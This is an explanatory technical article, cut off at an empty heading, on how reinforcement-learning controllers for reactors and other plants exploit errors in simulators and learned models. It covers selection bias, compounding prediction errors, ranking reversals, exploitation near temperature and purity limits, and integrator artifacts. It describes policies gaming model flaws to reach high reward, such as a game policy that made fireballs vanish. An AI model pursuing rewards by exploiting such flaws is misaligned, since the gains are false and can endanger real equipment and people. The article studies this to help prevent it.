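# How reinforcement-learning controllers exploit errors in process simulators and learned plant models

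## Why are plant controllers trained on models instead of on the plant?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a controller improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more. Chemical engineers have tried it on reactors, distillation columns, fermenters and other equipment, mostly within the last decade. They call the real process the plant, and very little of the learning takes place there. Engineers first build a model of the plant, train the controller on that model, and only then connect the controller to real valves and pumps. No model matches its plant exactly, and this plant-model mismatch makes model exploitation possible, in which the controller achieves a gain that exists in the model but not on the plant. *Balancing Specialization and Centralization* (2025), a benchmark study of industrial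 control, notes that agents may exploit unforeseen aspects of a simulation.

### A cooled reactor as the running example

A continuous stirred-tank reactor is a vessel with a steady inflow of raw material, a steady outflow of product and a stirrer that keeps the contents uniform. Bloor, Torraca and colleagues (2024), in *PC-Gym*, an open-source collection of simulated plants, include one in which substance A turns irreversibly into substance B. The reaction is exothermic, meaning that it gives off heat, and water flowing through a coil carries the heat away. Two balances describe the vessel, one for the concentration of A and one for the temperature:

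$$\frac{dC_A}{dt} = \frac{q\,(C_{A,f} - C_A)}{V} - v$$

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{q\,(T_f - T)}{V} + \frac{(-\Delta H_R)\,v}{\rho C_p} + \frac{UA\,(T_c - T)}{V \rho C_p}$$

The first term of each equation accounts for what the feed brings in and the outflow removes, where $q$ is the flow rate and $V$ the volume. The reaction runs at the rate $v = k\,e^{-E_A/RT}\,C_A$, where $k$ is a constant, $E_A$ the activation energy and $R$ the gas constant. The middle term of the second equation warms the vessel, because the heat of reaction $\Delta H_R$ is negative when a reaction releases heat. In that term, $\rho$ and $C_p$ are the density and heat capacity of the contents. The last term is the cooling, given by the heat-transfer coefficient $UA$ multiplied by the difference between the coolant temperature $T_c$ and the reactor temperature $T$.

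The reaction rate rises steeply with temperature. *Differential dynamic programming with stagewise equality and inequality constraints* (2024) uses an activation energy $E_A$ of 72,750 joules per mole for a reactor of this type. At that value, each extra kelvin around 324 K makes the reaction about 9% faster. A faster reaction releases more heat, which raises the temperature further. If the cooling cannot keep up, the temperature climbs rapidly and degrades the product, the reactor or both.

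In one of their tests, Bloor and colleagues require the temperature to stay between 321 and 327 K. The purity requirement takes the form of a target for the A that remains unreacted, and it pulls against the temperature limit, because leaving less A in the product takes a hotter reactor. Take the constants above, the 350 K feed of *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning* (2023) and a feed concentration of 1 mole per litre. Steady operation at 0.87 moles of A per litre then needs about 325.3 K, and 0.85 would need about 327.3 K, slightly over the limit. (Converting so little of the feed would make poor business. The reactor is a test problem, not a commercial design.)

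Reinforcement learning has its own vocabulary for such a task. The state is what the controller needs to know about the plant at a given moment, here the concentration and the temperature. The action is the coolant temperature, which the controller may set anywhere between 295 and 302 K. An episode is one complete trial, in this case 25 minutes divided into 60 steps of 25 seconds. After each step the controller receives a reward, equal to minus the squared distance between the concentration and its target, so a perfect step earns zero and every other step earns less. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps measurements to actions, and training adjusts it to solve

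$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t\, r_{t+1}\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{P}\left(x_t \in \mathbb{X} \text{ for all } t = 0,\dots,N\right) \ge 1-\omega$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $N$ the number of steps and $r$ the reward. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over disturbances, measurement noise and starting conditions, and the factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, can give later rewards less weight. The set $\mathbb{X}$ contains the permitted states. Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization*, state the limits in this form as a joint chance constraint, which requires the whole episode to stay within bounds with probability at least $1-\omega$. This is much stricter than requiring the same probability at each step. If the steps were independent, a limit that held with 99% probability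 at each of 60 steps would hold throughout an episode only about 55% of the time.

Standard reinforcement-learning algorithms maximize the return and have no separate mechanism for keeping the plant within its limits. Bloor and colleagues trained one reactor policy on the plain reward and another on a reward with a penalty proportional to the temperature excess. The empirical probability of violating the limits was 0.0727 for the first policy and 0.0003 for the second. Their formula defines this probability as a share of episodes, but their plots cover 50 repetitions, too few to produce a value as small as 0.0003. The figures are therefore probably shares of time steps, and the share of episodes with at least one violation may be higher.

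### Trial and error on real equipment

Each policy in the main PC-Gym comparison took 50,000 steps of training, which a simulator can run quickly. A real reactor with a step every 25 seconds would need about 14.5 days of uninterrupted operation, and the extraction column in the same collection, with one-hour steps, would need about 5.7 years. One training run is also rarely enough. Bloor and colleagues compared three ways of writing the reward for the reactor. Each needed a new run of 15,000 steps, and the resulting policies differed markedly. That comparison would take 13 days on real equipment.

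Two weeks may be feasible for a fast reactor, but the harder problem is that the reactor would make product that misses its specification during that time. A new policy usually starts from random parameters, so its early actions are arbitrary, and it has to keep trying unfamiliar actions later to find out whether they are better. Pan and colleagues conclude that, because of this random start, learning directly on an industrial plant would take prohibitive amounts of data.

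Training on the plant can also be dangerous. *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems* (2024), which also uses a stirred-tank reactor as a test case, warns that exceeding the limits on concentration or temperature can lead to tank failure or even an explosion. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, point out that process applications typically need the limits to hold at every step, both during and after training. Most constrained learning methods ensure only that the finished policy respects the limits on average.

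### From model to plant

Because of these obstacles, engineers usually build a model and train the policy on simulated episodes, or rollouts. They then test the policy, connect it to the plant, and in some cases continue training it there. Pan and colleagues add that the policy can start by imitating the controller already in service instead of starting at random. They expect further learning on the plant to correct for mismatch between the model and the plant, although this brings back some of the risk that the model was meant to remove.

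In *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, a policy learns on a mechanistic reactor model, and a conventional feedback controller then uses the learned relation between measurements and action to run the process. If the model turns out to be wrong, a second round of training uses measurements, actions and rewards from the real process.

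Testing controllers under too narrow a range of conditions can lead an engineer to choose the wrong one. In a PC-Gym experiment, Bloor and colleagues trained two policies on sudden changes in feed temperature to values between 330 and 370 K, one with soft actor-critic (SAC) and the other with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), both standard algorithms. They scored each policy by how far its return fell short of an ideal controller's. Within the training range the SAC policy did better, with an average shortfall of 77 against 139 for the DDPG policy. On a change to 375 K, only 5 K outside the range, the SAC policy did worse, with a shortfall of 525 against 408, and its aggressive action caused a large spike in reactor temperature.

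*DEPLOY-RL* (2026) proposes a formal procedure for deciding whether a trained policy can move from testing to use. The procedure clears the policy, rejects it or abstains, and under uncertainty it leaves the plant to a conventional controller. In trials on papermaking and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant, it kept wrong clearances to 4.4% with a coverage of 88.6%. The procedure depends on a validated simulator, so it cannot replace checking the model.

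### Three kinds of training model

A first-principles process simulator computes plant behaviour from mass and energy balances, reaction kinetics and thermodynamic property models. The two reactor equations above form a very small simulator of this kind. Commercial packages such as Aspen Plus can simulate entire separation trains, and Pan and colleagues cite earlier work that coupled such a package to a learning algorithm. Building a first-principles model takes a lot of labour and a deep understanding of the process. But Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* that these models may remain usable outside the conditions for which engineers have data, because mass and energy are conserved there too.

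A surrogate is a fast model fitted to data from a plant or from a slower simulator. For the reactor, it might be a neural network that takes the current concentration, temperature and coolant setting and predicts the concentration and temperature 25 seconds later. Building a surrogate requires little physical knowledge and is quick, but it usually takes more data, and the surrogate may not be valid far outside the range of that data. If the plant has always run between 322 and 326 K, the network will still return a prediction for 330 K, even though the records contain no data at that temperature.

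Hybrid models combine the two, for instance by keeping the reactor's balances and fitting only the reaction rate to data.

### Wrong numbers and wrong equations

Mismatch is parametric if the model has the right equations but the wrong numbers, and structural if the equations themselves are wrong. The survey by Bloor and colleagues makes the same distinction between uncertainty within a known model structure and doubt about whether the structure represents reality.

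*Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems* deliberately sets up a parametric case by giving the controller's estimated reactor model different parameter values from the reactor it controls. On a real plant, the same mismatch can develop gradually. Suppose deposits on the cooling coil have cut $UA$ to 10% below the value in the model. With the constants used earlier, the model predicts that coolant at about 300.4 K will hold the reactor at 325.3 K. On the fouled plant, that coolant setting leaves no steady state below about 380 K, so the temperature would run far past the limit unless the controller reacted. Coolant at about 297.7 K would restore the balance. This 10% error has used up more than a third of the range available to the controller.

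An example of a structural error is using the one-reaction model above for the reactor in *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024), where two reactions run side by side or in sequence, each with its own heat of reaction. The model would lack a source of heat. An engineer could adjust $k$ or $UA$ until the model fits at one temperature, but the error would return at another because the second reaction responds differently to temperature. Simplifying assumptions have the same effect when they fail. *SMPL* (2022), another collection of simulated plants, assumes in its reactor model that the contents are perfectly mixed and lose no heat to the surroundings. No choice of constants would make such a model correct for a large vessel with a hot spot near the feed pipe.

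### The established alternative

A learned policy would have to replace or complement model predictive control (MPC), called NMPC when the model is nonlinear. At every step, MPC starts from the current state, uses a model to search for the best sequence of actions over a short horizon, applies the first action, and repeats the calculation with new measurements. On the PC-Gym reactor, the horizon is 17 steps, about seven minutes, and the temperature limits can be included as explicit constraints. *Systematic Review of Reinforcement Learning in Process Industries* (Paz Ramos and Busboom, 2025) describes MPC as the long-dominant approach to processes with many interacting variables and limits, but notes that it depends on accurate models, which are expensive to maintain. A learned policy needs only a quick evaluation of a network while it runs, but training has already built the model's errors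 into it. The best learned policy came within 0.008 of NMPC on a normalized scale of return on the PC-Gym reactor, but the best policies fell short by 0.211 on PC-Gym's crystallizer and 0.579 on its set of four connected water tanks. In these comparisons, NMPC had a perfect model and knew the disturbances in advance, and the policies were trained and tested on the same simulator, so the results don't show how well either method handles a mismatch between model and plant.

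### Where the methods are in use

The 2025 survey by Bloor and colleagues sorts applications into four areas: batch processes such as crystallization and polymerization, regulatory control (holding variables at their targets), scheduling those targets for economic benefit, and supply chains. Many of the continuous-control studies use actor-critic algorithms, which train a policy together with a critic, a learned function that estimates the future return of an action in a given state.

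The survey describes a real deployment in which a policy controlled acidity in open photobioreactors, which grow algae in sunlight. The policy first learned offline by imitating a conventional controller. The researchers then adjusted it daily on the running process and obtained better tracking with less control effort. Such deployments are rare, and the survey finds a persistent gap between success in simulation and industrial use, which it tentatively attributes to the amount of data the algorithms need.

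Paz Ramos and Busboom screened 190 records from two databases and kept 62 studies, of which 51.6% concern process control and 30.6% the chemical industry. They report that most of the studies were validated mainly in simulation, but give no figure. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) likewise lists applications to cooling systems and industrial parks that all ran only in simulation, and finds very few studies of real deployment. For most published controllers, then, the reported return comes from a model, often the same one used to train the policy.

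## Why does training on a wrong model produce false gains, and why near limits?

When a model is wrong, the return calculated on it differs from the return on the plant, but much of that difference does little harm. A policy trained on a slightly inaccurate reactor model may hold the vessel half a kelvin from the best temperature and get a slightly lower return. But training also selects among a very large number of policies by their return in the model, which favors policies that the model overrates. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, also distinguishes between model errors that merely make a policy suboptimal and errors that a learning algorithm exploits to reach high rewards, with potentially catastrophic failures.

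### Gains that exist only in the model

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, measured a clear false gain in a video game in which the player dodges monsters' fireballs. They trained a neural network to imitate the game, trained a policy entirely inside the network, and tested the policy in the real game. The return was the number of time steps the player survived, up to 2,100. With the network's randomness at the lowest setting they tried, the policy survived an average of 2,086 steps in the network but only 193 in the real game, fewer than the 210 steps survived by a policy that moved at random.

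In early experiments, the policy found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from shooting or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Neither trick works in the game. When the researchers made the model's predictions more random, a newly trained policy survived 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the game. The model was still wrong (it did not track the number of monsters correctly), but the added randomness made the task harder than the real one, so the policy had to learn to dodge the fireballs.

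### Earlier names for the problem

Researchers described the problem long before they agreed on a name for it. Schneider (1996) showed in *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning* that a planner that treats its learned model as correct can crash the system it controls. "Exploiting" in that title refers to the remedy of using a model's estimates of its own uncertainty. Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011), in *PILCO*, used the term "model bias" for the assumption that a learned model resembles the real environment closely enough. Their method included the model's uncertainty in its long-term predictions and learned to swing up and balance a real pendulum on a cart from 17.5 seconds of experience.

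The present meaning of "exploit" spread with deep learning. Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, reported that policies exploit regions where the model has too little data. Ha and Schmidhuber titled their discussion of the fireballs "Cheating the World Model", and Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, wrote of "model exploitation". According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), that phrase became established after those two papers. Roboticists had discussed the same failure since the 1990s, calling it the gap between simulation and reality.

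### The best-looking of a hundred recipes

Selection alone can produce a false gain. Suppose an engineer uses a model to choose among 100 recipes for a batch reactor. All of them would earn the same on the plant, and the model rates each one with an independent random error from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The recipe with the highest rating is then the one with the largest error, and the largest of 100 such errors averages about $2.5\,s$. If the engineer picks that recipe, the plant will earn on average about $2.5\,s$ less than the model predicted. With 10 recipes the average shortfall would be $1.5\,s$, and with 10,000 it would be $3.9\,s$. Training a neural network involves many more comparisons than that, but similar policies visit similar states and share much of their error, so the effective number of independent candidates is smaller than the number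 of comparisons.

In this example the predicted gain is false, but the engineer's choice does no harm because all the recipes are equally good. The choice does harm when the model is less reliable for some recipes than for others. Suppose 90 of the recipes resemble past operation, and the model's errors on them have a standard deviation of 1. The other 10 are unfamiliar, with errors of standard deviation 5, and each would actually earn 3 units less than a familiar recipe. The best rating among the familiar recipes then averages about 2.5 units above their true value, while the best among the unfamiliar ones averages about 4.7 units above that same value. The engineer will choose an unfamiliar recipe, which is worse than any familiar one, roughly three times in four.

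A short inequality separates the two sources of loss. Write $J(\pi)$ for the return of a policy on the plant and $\hat J(\pi)$ for its return in the model. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy on the plant and $\hat\pi$ the best in the model. Then

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \big[J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)\big]$$

because $\hat\pi$ has the highest return in the model, so $\hat J(\pi^*)$ cannot exceed $\hat J(\hat\pi)$. The first bracket is the amount by which the model underrates the truly best policy. If the model's errors average out to zero, so does this bracket. The other bracket is the amount by which the model overrates the winner, and selection pushes it above zero.

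Kurutach and colleagues observed this effect in simulated robots that swim, hop and run. They found that policy optimization moved towards areas with little data, where the model's predictions could be wrong in the policy's favour. Standard precautions against overfitting were not enough. Cross-validation checks a model on data similar to its training data, but training the policy moves it away from such data. Stopping the training when the return no longer improved from a separate set of starting states helped only partly, because the same model, with the same consistent errors, calculated the return. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026), also on robot learning, describes this kind of exploitation as typical.

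### How small errors grow over a rollout

A model with accurate predictions one step ahead can still be far off after many steps. In a rollout, each predicted state is the starting point for the next prediction. The first prediction begins from the true state and misses by at most some amount $\epsilon$. The next one begins from a slightly wrong state, so it carries the old error forward, multiplied by some factor, and adds a new error of up to $\epsilon$. Song, Wang and Li (2026), in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization*, state the resulting bound after $k$ steps:

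$$\|\hat z_{t+k} - z_{t+k}\| \;\le\; \epsilon\,\big(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{k-1}\big)$$

Here $z$ is the true state and $\hat z$ the predicted one. The Lipschitz constant $L$ is the largest factor by which one step of the model can multiply the distance between two states. If $L$ is below 1, old errors fade and the total stays bounded, but if $L$ is above 1, the total grows exponentially.

The reactor from the previous section can behave either way. In a linear approximation of the two balances near its steady state at 325.3 K, errors shrink by about a third with every 25-second step. With coolant at 300 K, the same equations have another steady state at 350 K, where half of the A has reacted. There an error more than triples with each step, because the reaction's heat release rises faster with temperature than the cooling does. If one treats the error as a single number and uses these factors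 as $L$, a one-step error of 0.01 K never adds up to more than about 0.03 K at the cooler point, but could reach 1.6 K at the hotter point after five steps, or about two minutes. A policy that responds to temperature changes these factors, because its actions depend on the predicted state and can damp or amplify the error.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar growth rate and links it to exploitation: the more an agent plans inside a flawed model, the more it may exploit the errors. This is one reason many methods use short rollouts. The problem hardly appeared in *Dream-MPC* (2026), where a policy had to swing up a simulated two-link pendulum. Over ten test episodes for each of three training runs, the predicted and actual returns differed only slightly. The paper suggests that the prediction horizon was short enough and that replanning at every step helped compensate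 for model errors, but cautions that models of other systems may be less accurate.

Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, doubts that accumulation as such deserves the blame. The argument starts from a standard result, the simulation lemma:

$$|J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi)| \;\le\; \frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\|\hat P - P\|_1\big]$$

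where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return, $\hat P$ and $P$ are the probabilities of the next state in the model and on the plant, and the average runs over the states and actions that the policy encounters on the plant. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon, a rough measure of how many future steps count. As a share of the largest possible return, the error therefore grows in proportion to the horizon, not exponentially. Jiang points out that few deep-learning researchers minimize the error in this formula. They usually fit a model to reduce the distance between predicted and actual states, and a small distance does not guarantee a small difference in probabilities.

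The phrase "that the policy encounters on the plant" matters as well, because a new policy may visit states that the recorded data do not cover. Janner and colleagues account for this with two quantities: the model error $\epsilon_m$ on the states visited by the policy that collected the data, and the distance $\epsilon_\pi$ between that policy and the new one. They prove that the return on the plant is at least the return in the model minus

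$$\frac{2\gamma\, r_{\max}(\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{4\, r_{\max}\,\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step. Take $r_{\max} = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, so that no policy can earn more than 10. With $\epsilon_m = 0.01$ and an unchanged policy, the deduction is 1.8. If the policy moves away by $\epsilon_\pi = 0.1$, the deduction rises to 41.8 and the guarantee becomes empty. Janner and colleagues consider the bound too pessimistic. In their measurements, model error did rise as the policy departed from the data, but it rose more slowly when the model had more data to learn from.

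### When two models rank policies differently

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* approaches the subject through rankings instead of the size of errors. Take a plant and a simulator with the same reward. They are exploitable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad \hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi)$$

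Policy $\pi$ is better on the plant, but $\pi'$ is better in the simulator. Such a reversal can occur even if the simulator's returns are accurate to within 1%, and can be absent even if every return is wrong. The definition requires only that a reversed pair exists, not that training finds one, so it covers more than the false gain of a particular trained policy.

The paper proves that reversed pairs are practically unavoidable when the set of policies contains at least one policy together with every sufficiently small variation of it. The two exceptions are when all policies in the set earn the same return in one of the models, and when both models rank the policies identically.

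For each policy, the proof compares the direction of change that raises the return fastest in the simulator with the one that does so on the plant. If the two directions differ for any policy, some small change to that policy raises the return in the simulator and lowers it on the plant. A step backward and a step forward along that change then give two policies that the simulator and the plant rank in opposite order. If the directions agree on even a small region of policies, they agree for all policies, because the return is a ratio of polynomials in the policy's action probabilities. The two models are then equivalent.

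Limiting the search to good policies does not help, because the result also holds for the set of all policies whose return lies within any fixed distance of the best. For a finite list, such as the 100 recipes, a reversal is no longer certain, but the paper gives no general condition that rules it out. A wrong model is harder to deal with in this respect than a wrong reward, because Skalse and colleagues showed in 2022 that for nearly any finite list of policies, some imperfect reward causes no reversals.

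### The safe horizon

Most small reversals would not worry a plant manager. The paper therefore introduces a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and counts a reversed pair only if the two policies differ by more than $\varepsilon$ on the plant and by more than $\varepsilon$ the other way in the simulator. It measures the model error $\delta$ as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any outcome, over all states and actions. With rewards between 0 and 1, no reversal beyond the tolerance can occur as long as the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ does not exceed

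$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

If the tolerance is 1, the most a policy can earn in one step, then a model error of 0.01 gives a square root of $\sqrt{400} = 20$ and a safe horizon of $(2+20)/2 = 11$ steps. Reducing the error to 0.0001 gives a square root of 200 and a safe horizon of 101 steps. Making the model a hundred times more accurate therefore makes the safe horizon only about nine times as long.

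The formula follows from a sharper version of the simulation lemma. For an effective horizon $h$, the return of any policy differs between the two models by at most

$$B = h - \frac{h}{1+(h-1)\delta}$$

For two policies to swap rank by more than $\varepsilon$ in both models, their errors must add up to more than $2\varepsilon$, which is impossible if $B$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$. The safe horizon is the value of $h$ at which $B$ equals $\varepsilon$.

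The number of steps allowed grows slowly as the error falls, partly because the tolerance is fixed at one unit. That is 9% of the largest possible return over 11 steps but only 1% over 101. If the tolerance is instead 10% of the largest possible return, the same expression for $B$ gives a limit of about 12 steps at an error of 0.01 and about 1,100 at 0.0001.

No general formula can give a tighter bound, because a simple example reaches this one exactly. In the example, a plant earns 1 per step until it trips and nothing afterwards. One coolant setting never causes a trip, and another causes one with a probability of 1% per step. The simulator swaps the two settings. Over an effective horizon of 11 steps, the first setting earns 11 on the plant and the second earns 10, but in the simulator these values are reversed.

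The theory assumes finite numbers of states and actions, whereas process temperatures and valve positions vary continuously. It also uses the largest error anywhere, including in states the plant never enters, and even small prediction errors can make $\delta$ large. Suppose random disturbances shift the reactor temperature by a standard deviation of 0.2 K per step. A $\delta$ of 0.01 then requires the simulator's average prediction to be right to within about 0.005 K in every state. If neither the plant nor the simulator has any randomness, a discrepancy of any size makes $\delta$ equal to 1, and the safe horizon at a tolerance of 1 is two steps. An engineer could hardly certify a real simulator with this formula, but it shows how quickly the required accuracy rises with the horizon.

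### Wrong models that still give the right control

A model can be badly wrong and still lead to the right decisions. A simulator that overstates profit by 500 euros per hour in all conditions leaves every choice unchanged. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a less obvious example with three states and a policy with one adjustable parameter. The inaccurate model mixes the true probabilities with 30% pure chance, which makes some of them wrong by up to 14 percentage points. With an effective horizon of 10 steps, $B$ would allow reversals of up to about 5.6 out of a possible 10. None occur, because returns rise with the parameter in both the true and the inaccurate model.

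Malikopoulos (2026), in *When an Approximate Model Suffices for Optimal Control*, derives conditions under which the best control for the model is also the best for the plant. The plant and the model run side by side with the same input, and the model's cost includes a penalty on the distance between their states. At each instant, optimal control theory selects the action $u$ that minimizes the Hamiltonian,

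$$H = \ell(x,u) + \lambda^\top f(x,u)$$

where $\ell$ is the current cost, $f$ the rate of change of the state $x$, and $\lambda$ the costate, which expresses how a small change in the state would affect future cost. The penalty on the distance does not depend on the action at that instant, so it has no direct influence on the choice. If both Hamiltonians are strictly convex in the action and have the same slope at the model's chosen action, that action is optimal for the plant too. When the cost of control effort is quadratic, it is sufficient that the action has the same effect on the rate of change in model and plant, and that their states and costates agree along the optimal path.

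These are strong conditions. The derivation assumes a deterministic plant whose state is fully measured, and calculating the plant's costate requires the plant's own equations, which the engineer lacks. The result is more useful for deciding where to focus modelling effort, because an error in how profit and the state respond to the action does more damage than an equally large error in their overall level.

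### Three kelvin at a temperature limit

A simulator error that is harmless below a limit can produce a false gain at the limit. Suppose the profit from a reactor rises by 100 euros per hour for each extra kelvin, up to 400 K. Above 400 K the product starts to degrade and the extra profit disappears. The simulator relates heat input to profit correctly up to that point, but its temperature is 3 K too low. In the simulator, degradation therefore starts at a heat input that would bring the real vessel to 403 K.

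Training raises the heat input until the simulated temperature reaches 400 K. The real vessel is then at 403 K, and the calculated profit includes 300 euros per hour that the plant never earns. The degraded product adds a further cost. In the ranking theory, running at 400 K and running at 403 K are a reversed pair.

If the simulator reads 3 K high instead, the policy stops when the real vessel is at 397 K. The plant earns 300 euros per hour less than it could, but it does earn the profit the simulator predicts, and the product is sound. The temperature error averages zero across the two cases, but the false profit averages 150 euros per hour.

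The error is expensive at the limit because profit is still rising steeply there. If profit had instead peaked smoothly at 400 K and fallen by, say, 5 euros per hour times the square of the distance from the peak in kelvin, running 3 K too hot would have cost only 45 euros per hour. Maximizing profit often pushes a process to limits where profit is still rising steeply, as with purity and temperature in the reactor of the previous section.

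Selection increases the false profit. Suppose the engineer can run the reactor in ten ways, with different feed rates and catalysts, and the simulator's temperature error varies among them with a standard deviation of 3 K. If they are otherwise equally profitable, the search will favour the one whose temperature the simulator underestimates most. On average, that underestimate is 4.6 K, which adds 460 euros per hour of false profit. A constraint margin, which keeps the policy some distance below the limit, would remove part of this false profit but also some real profit.

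### Few records close to the limit

Plant records could reveal such an error, but they tend to be sparsest where the policy drives the process. In the typical scenario in Schneider's paper, a company runs a production line conservatively, so the available data cover only a small region and cannot support an accurate model over the whole potential range. For example, if operators hold the reactor at 396 K and its hourly average varies around that value with a standard deviation of 1 K, a year's 8,760 hourly records will include about 12 above 399 K and probably none above 400 K. The few high readings are likely to come from upsets, when other conditions were also unusual.

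In Schneider's experiment, a controller had to move a simulated cart to a target as fast as possible without dropping the pole balanced on it. The paper likens this task to cooking, mixing and cooling processes, which are easy to hold steady but hard to move quickly. A cautious linear controller supplied 50 data points for a model. A planner that treated this model as exact succeeded from a distance of 12 units but dropped the pole from farther away, because the best path in the model led far outside the data. Another planner used the same 50 points but accounted for the uncertainty of each prediction, and it moved the cart 17 units without dropping the pole. It was very cautious at first, but as it gathered more data over three trials, it roughly halved the penalty it was minimizing.

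Deisenroth and Rasmussen explain why the first kind of planner gets no warning. Many functions fit a small data set equally well, and a model that commits to one of them makes essentially arbitrary predictions away from the data with full confidence. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, likewise say exploitation occurs in regions that the data cover poorly. Their example is a maze where a simulated path reaches the goal in three steps instead of seven by passing through a wall.

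Plant behaviour also often changes near a process limit, which makes errors there harder to avoid. In the example, all the records from below 400 K fit a straight line with a slope of 100 euros per kelvin. They don't show the degradation that begins at 400 K, so a surrogate fitted to them may extend the line past that temperature. More data from normal operation would make the line more precise but would not correct this error.

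### The cliff at a purity threshold

The reward also drops suddenly at some limits. Suppose a product sells for 1,000 euros per tonne if its purity is at least 99.50% and for 600 euros otherwise, and each additional 0.01 percentage points of purity costs 1 euro per tonne in steam. In a simulator without disturbances, the best policy keeps purity at exactly 99.50%, since anything purer wastes steam. If the simulator overstates purity by 0.02 points, the real product comes out at 99.48% and sells for 400 euros less per tonne, although the missing purity would have cost only 2 euros per tonne in steam.

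Jiang's analysis shows what goes wrong mathematically. A small distance between predicted and actual states guarantees a small error in the return if the value function $V$, the expected return from a given state, is smooth in the sense that

$$|V(s) - V(\tilde s)| \;\le\; L\,\|s - \tilde s\|$$

for all pairs of states $s$ and $\tilde s$ and some fixed number $L$. At the purity threshold, two states that are almost identical can differ by 400 euros per tonne, so no such number exists. In linear control problems with quadratic costs, by contrast, the value function is always quadratic and therefore smooth, and Jiang names them as a case in which learning from a model works both in theory and in practice.

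When the simulator includes random variation, expected profit falls steeply near the threshold instead of dropping all at once. If purity varies around its target with a standard deviation of 0.02 points, the most profitable target in the example is about 99.56%, and about 0.15% of the product misses the specification. The same overstatement of 0.02 points then raises the rejected share to 2.5%. The extra rejects cost about 9 euros per tonne, compared with 400 when the simulator had no variation and the policy aimed exactly at the threshold.

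## Which numerical and thermodynamic faults in process simulators can a policy exploit?

In the examples so far, the simulator had wrong constants or missing equations but solved its equations correctly. Real simulation software adds further errors because it advances time in finite steps, stops iterating once an answer meets a set tolerance, and calculates mixture properties from formulas fitted to limited measurements. Engineers usually check these approximations around normal operation, but, as *Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation* (2022) points out, a policy in training can drive the process into unexpected states. The policy can exploit an error in such a state if the error raises the reward and the policy's actions can bring it about.

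### Time steps that are too long

Consider a vessel that cools towards the coolant temperature $T_c$ at a rate proportional to the remaining difference:

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = -k\,(T - T_c)$$

The explicit Euler method is the simplest way to simulate a vessel at temperature $T$ cooling toward its coolant temperature $T_c$. It holds the current rate of change constant over each step of length $h$, so each step multiplies $T - T_c$ by $1 - kh$, where $k$ is the cooling rate constant. The exact factor is $e^{-kh}$. With $k = 1.5$ per minute and a one-minute step, the Euler factor is $-0.5$, so a vessel that starts 100 K above the coolant temperature ends the minute 50 K below it, which is physically impossible. In the exact solution, the vessel is still about 22 K above the coolant temperature.

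Suppose operators may empty the vessel once its contents are no more than 5 K warmer than the coolant. The real vessel takes two minutes to cool that far, but the simulated one takes a single step. A policy rewarded for short batches would save a minute per batch in the simulator that it could not save in the real plant.

An engineer checking the simulated temperatures would notice a vessel colder than its coolant. But if the policy can change $k$ by adjusting the coolant flow, it may settle on $k = 1$ per minute. The Euler factor is then zero, so the simulated vessel reaches the coolant temperature in one step and stays there. This looks like excellent control, although the real vessel would still be 37 K too warm. Shorter steps reduce the error but don't change its direction, because $1 - kh$ is less than $e^{-kh}$ for every step length. With $k = 1.5$ and steps of 0.1 minutes, the simulated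 vessel is 19.7 K above the coolant after one minute, while the real vessel is 22.3 K above it.

Implicit methods, which calculate the rate of change from the state at the end of the step, avoid the overshoot. One step of the implicit Euler method would leave the vessel 40 K above the coolant, which is too warm but physically possible. But implicit methods can make an unstable process look stable. At the cooled reactor's unstable steady state of 350 K, a deviation of 1 K grows to about 17 K within a minute in the linear approximation used earlier. An implicit Euler step of one minute multiplies the deviation by $-0.55$, so it dies out in the simulator. Without a temperature limit, a policy could run the simulated reactor at 350 K with almost no control effort and convert far more of A than at 325.3 K, but on the plant the temperature would soon drift away from 350 K.

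Many integrators set the step length automatically, shortening each step until its estimated error falls below a tolerance. A loose tolerance still allows smaller versions of the same errors. Repeating a simulation with shorter steps exposes most of them.

### Clipped values and unfinished calculations

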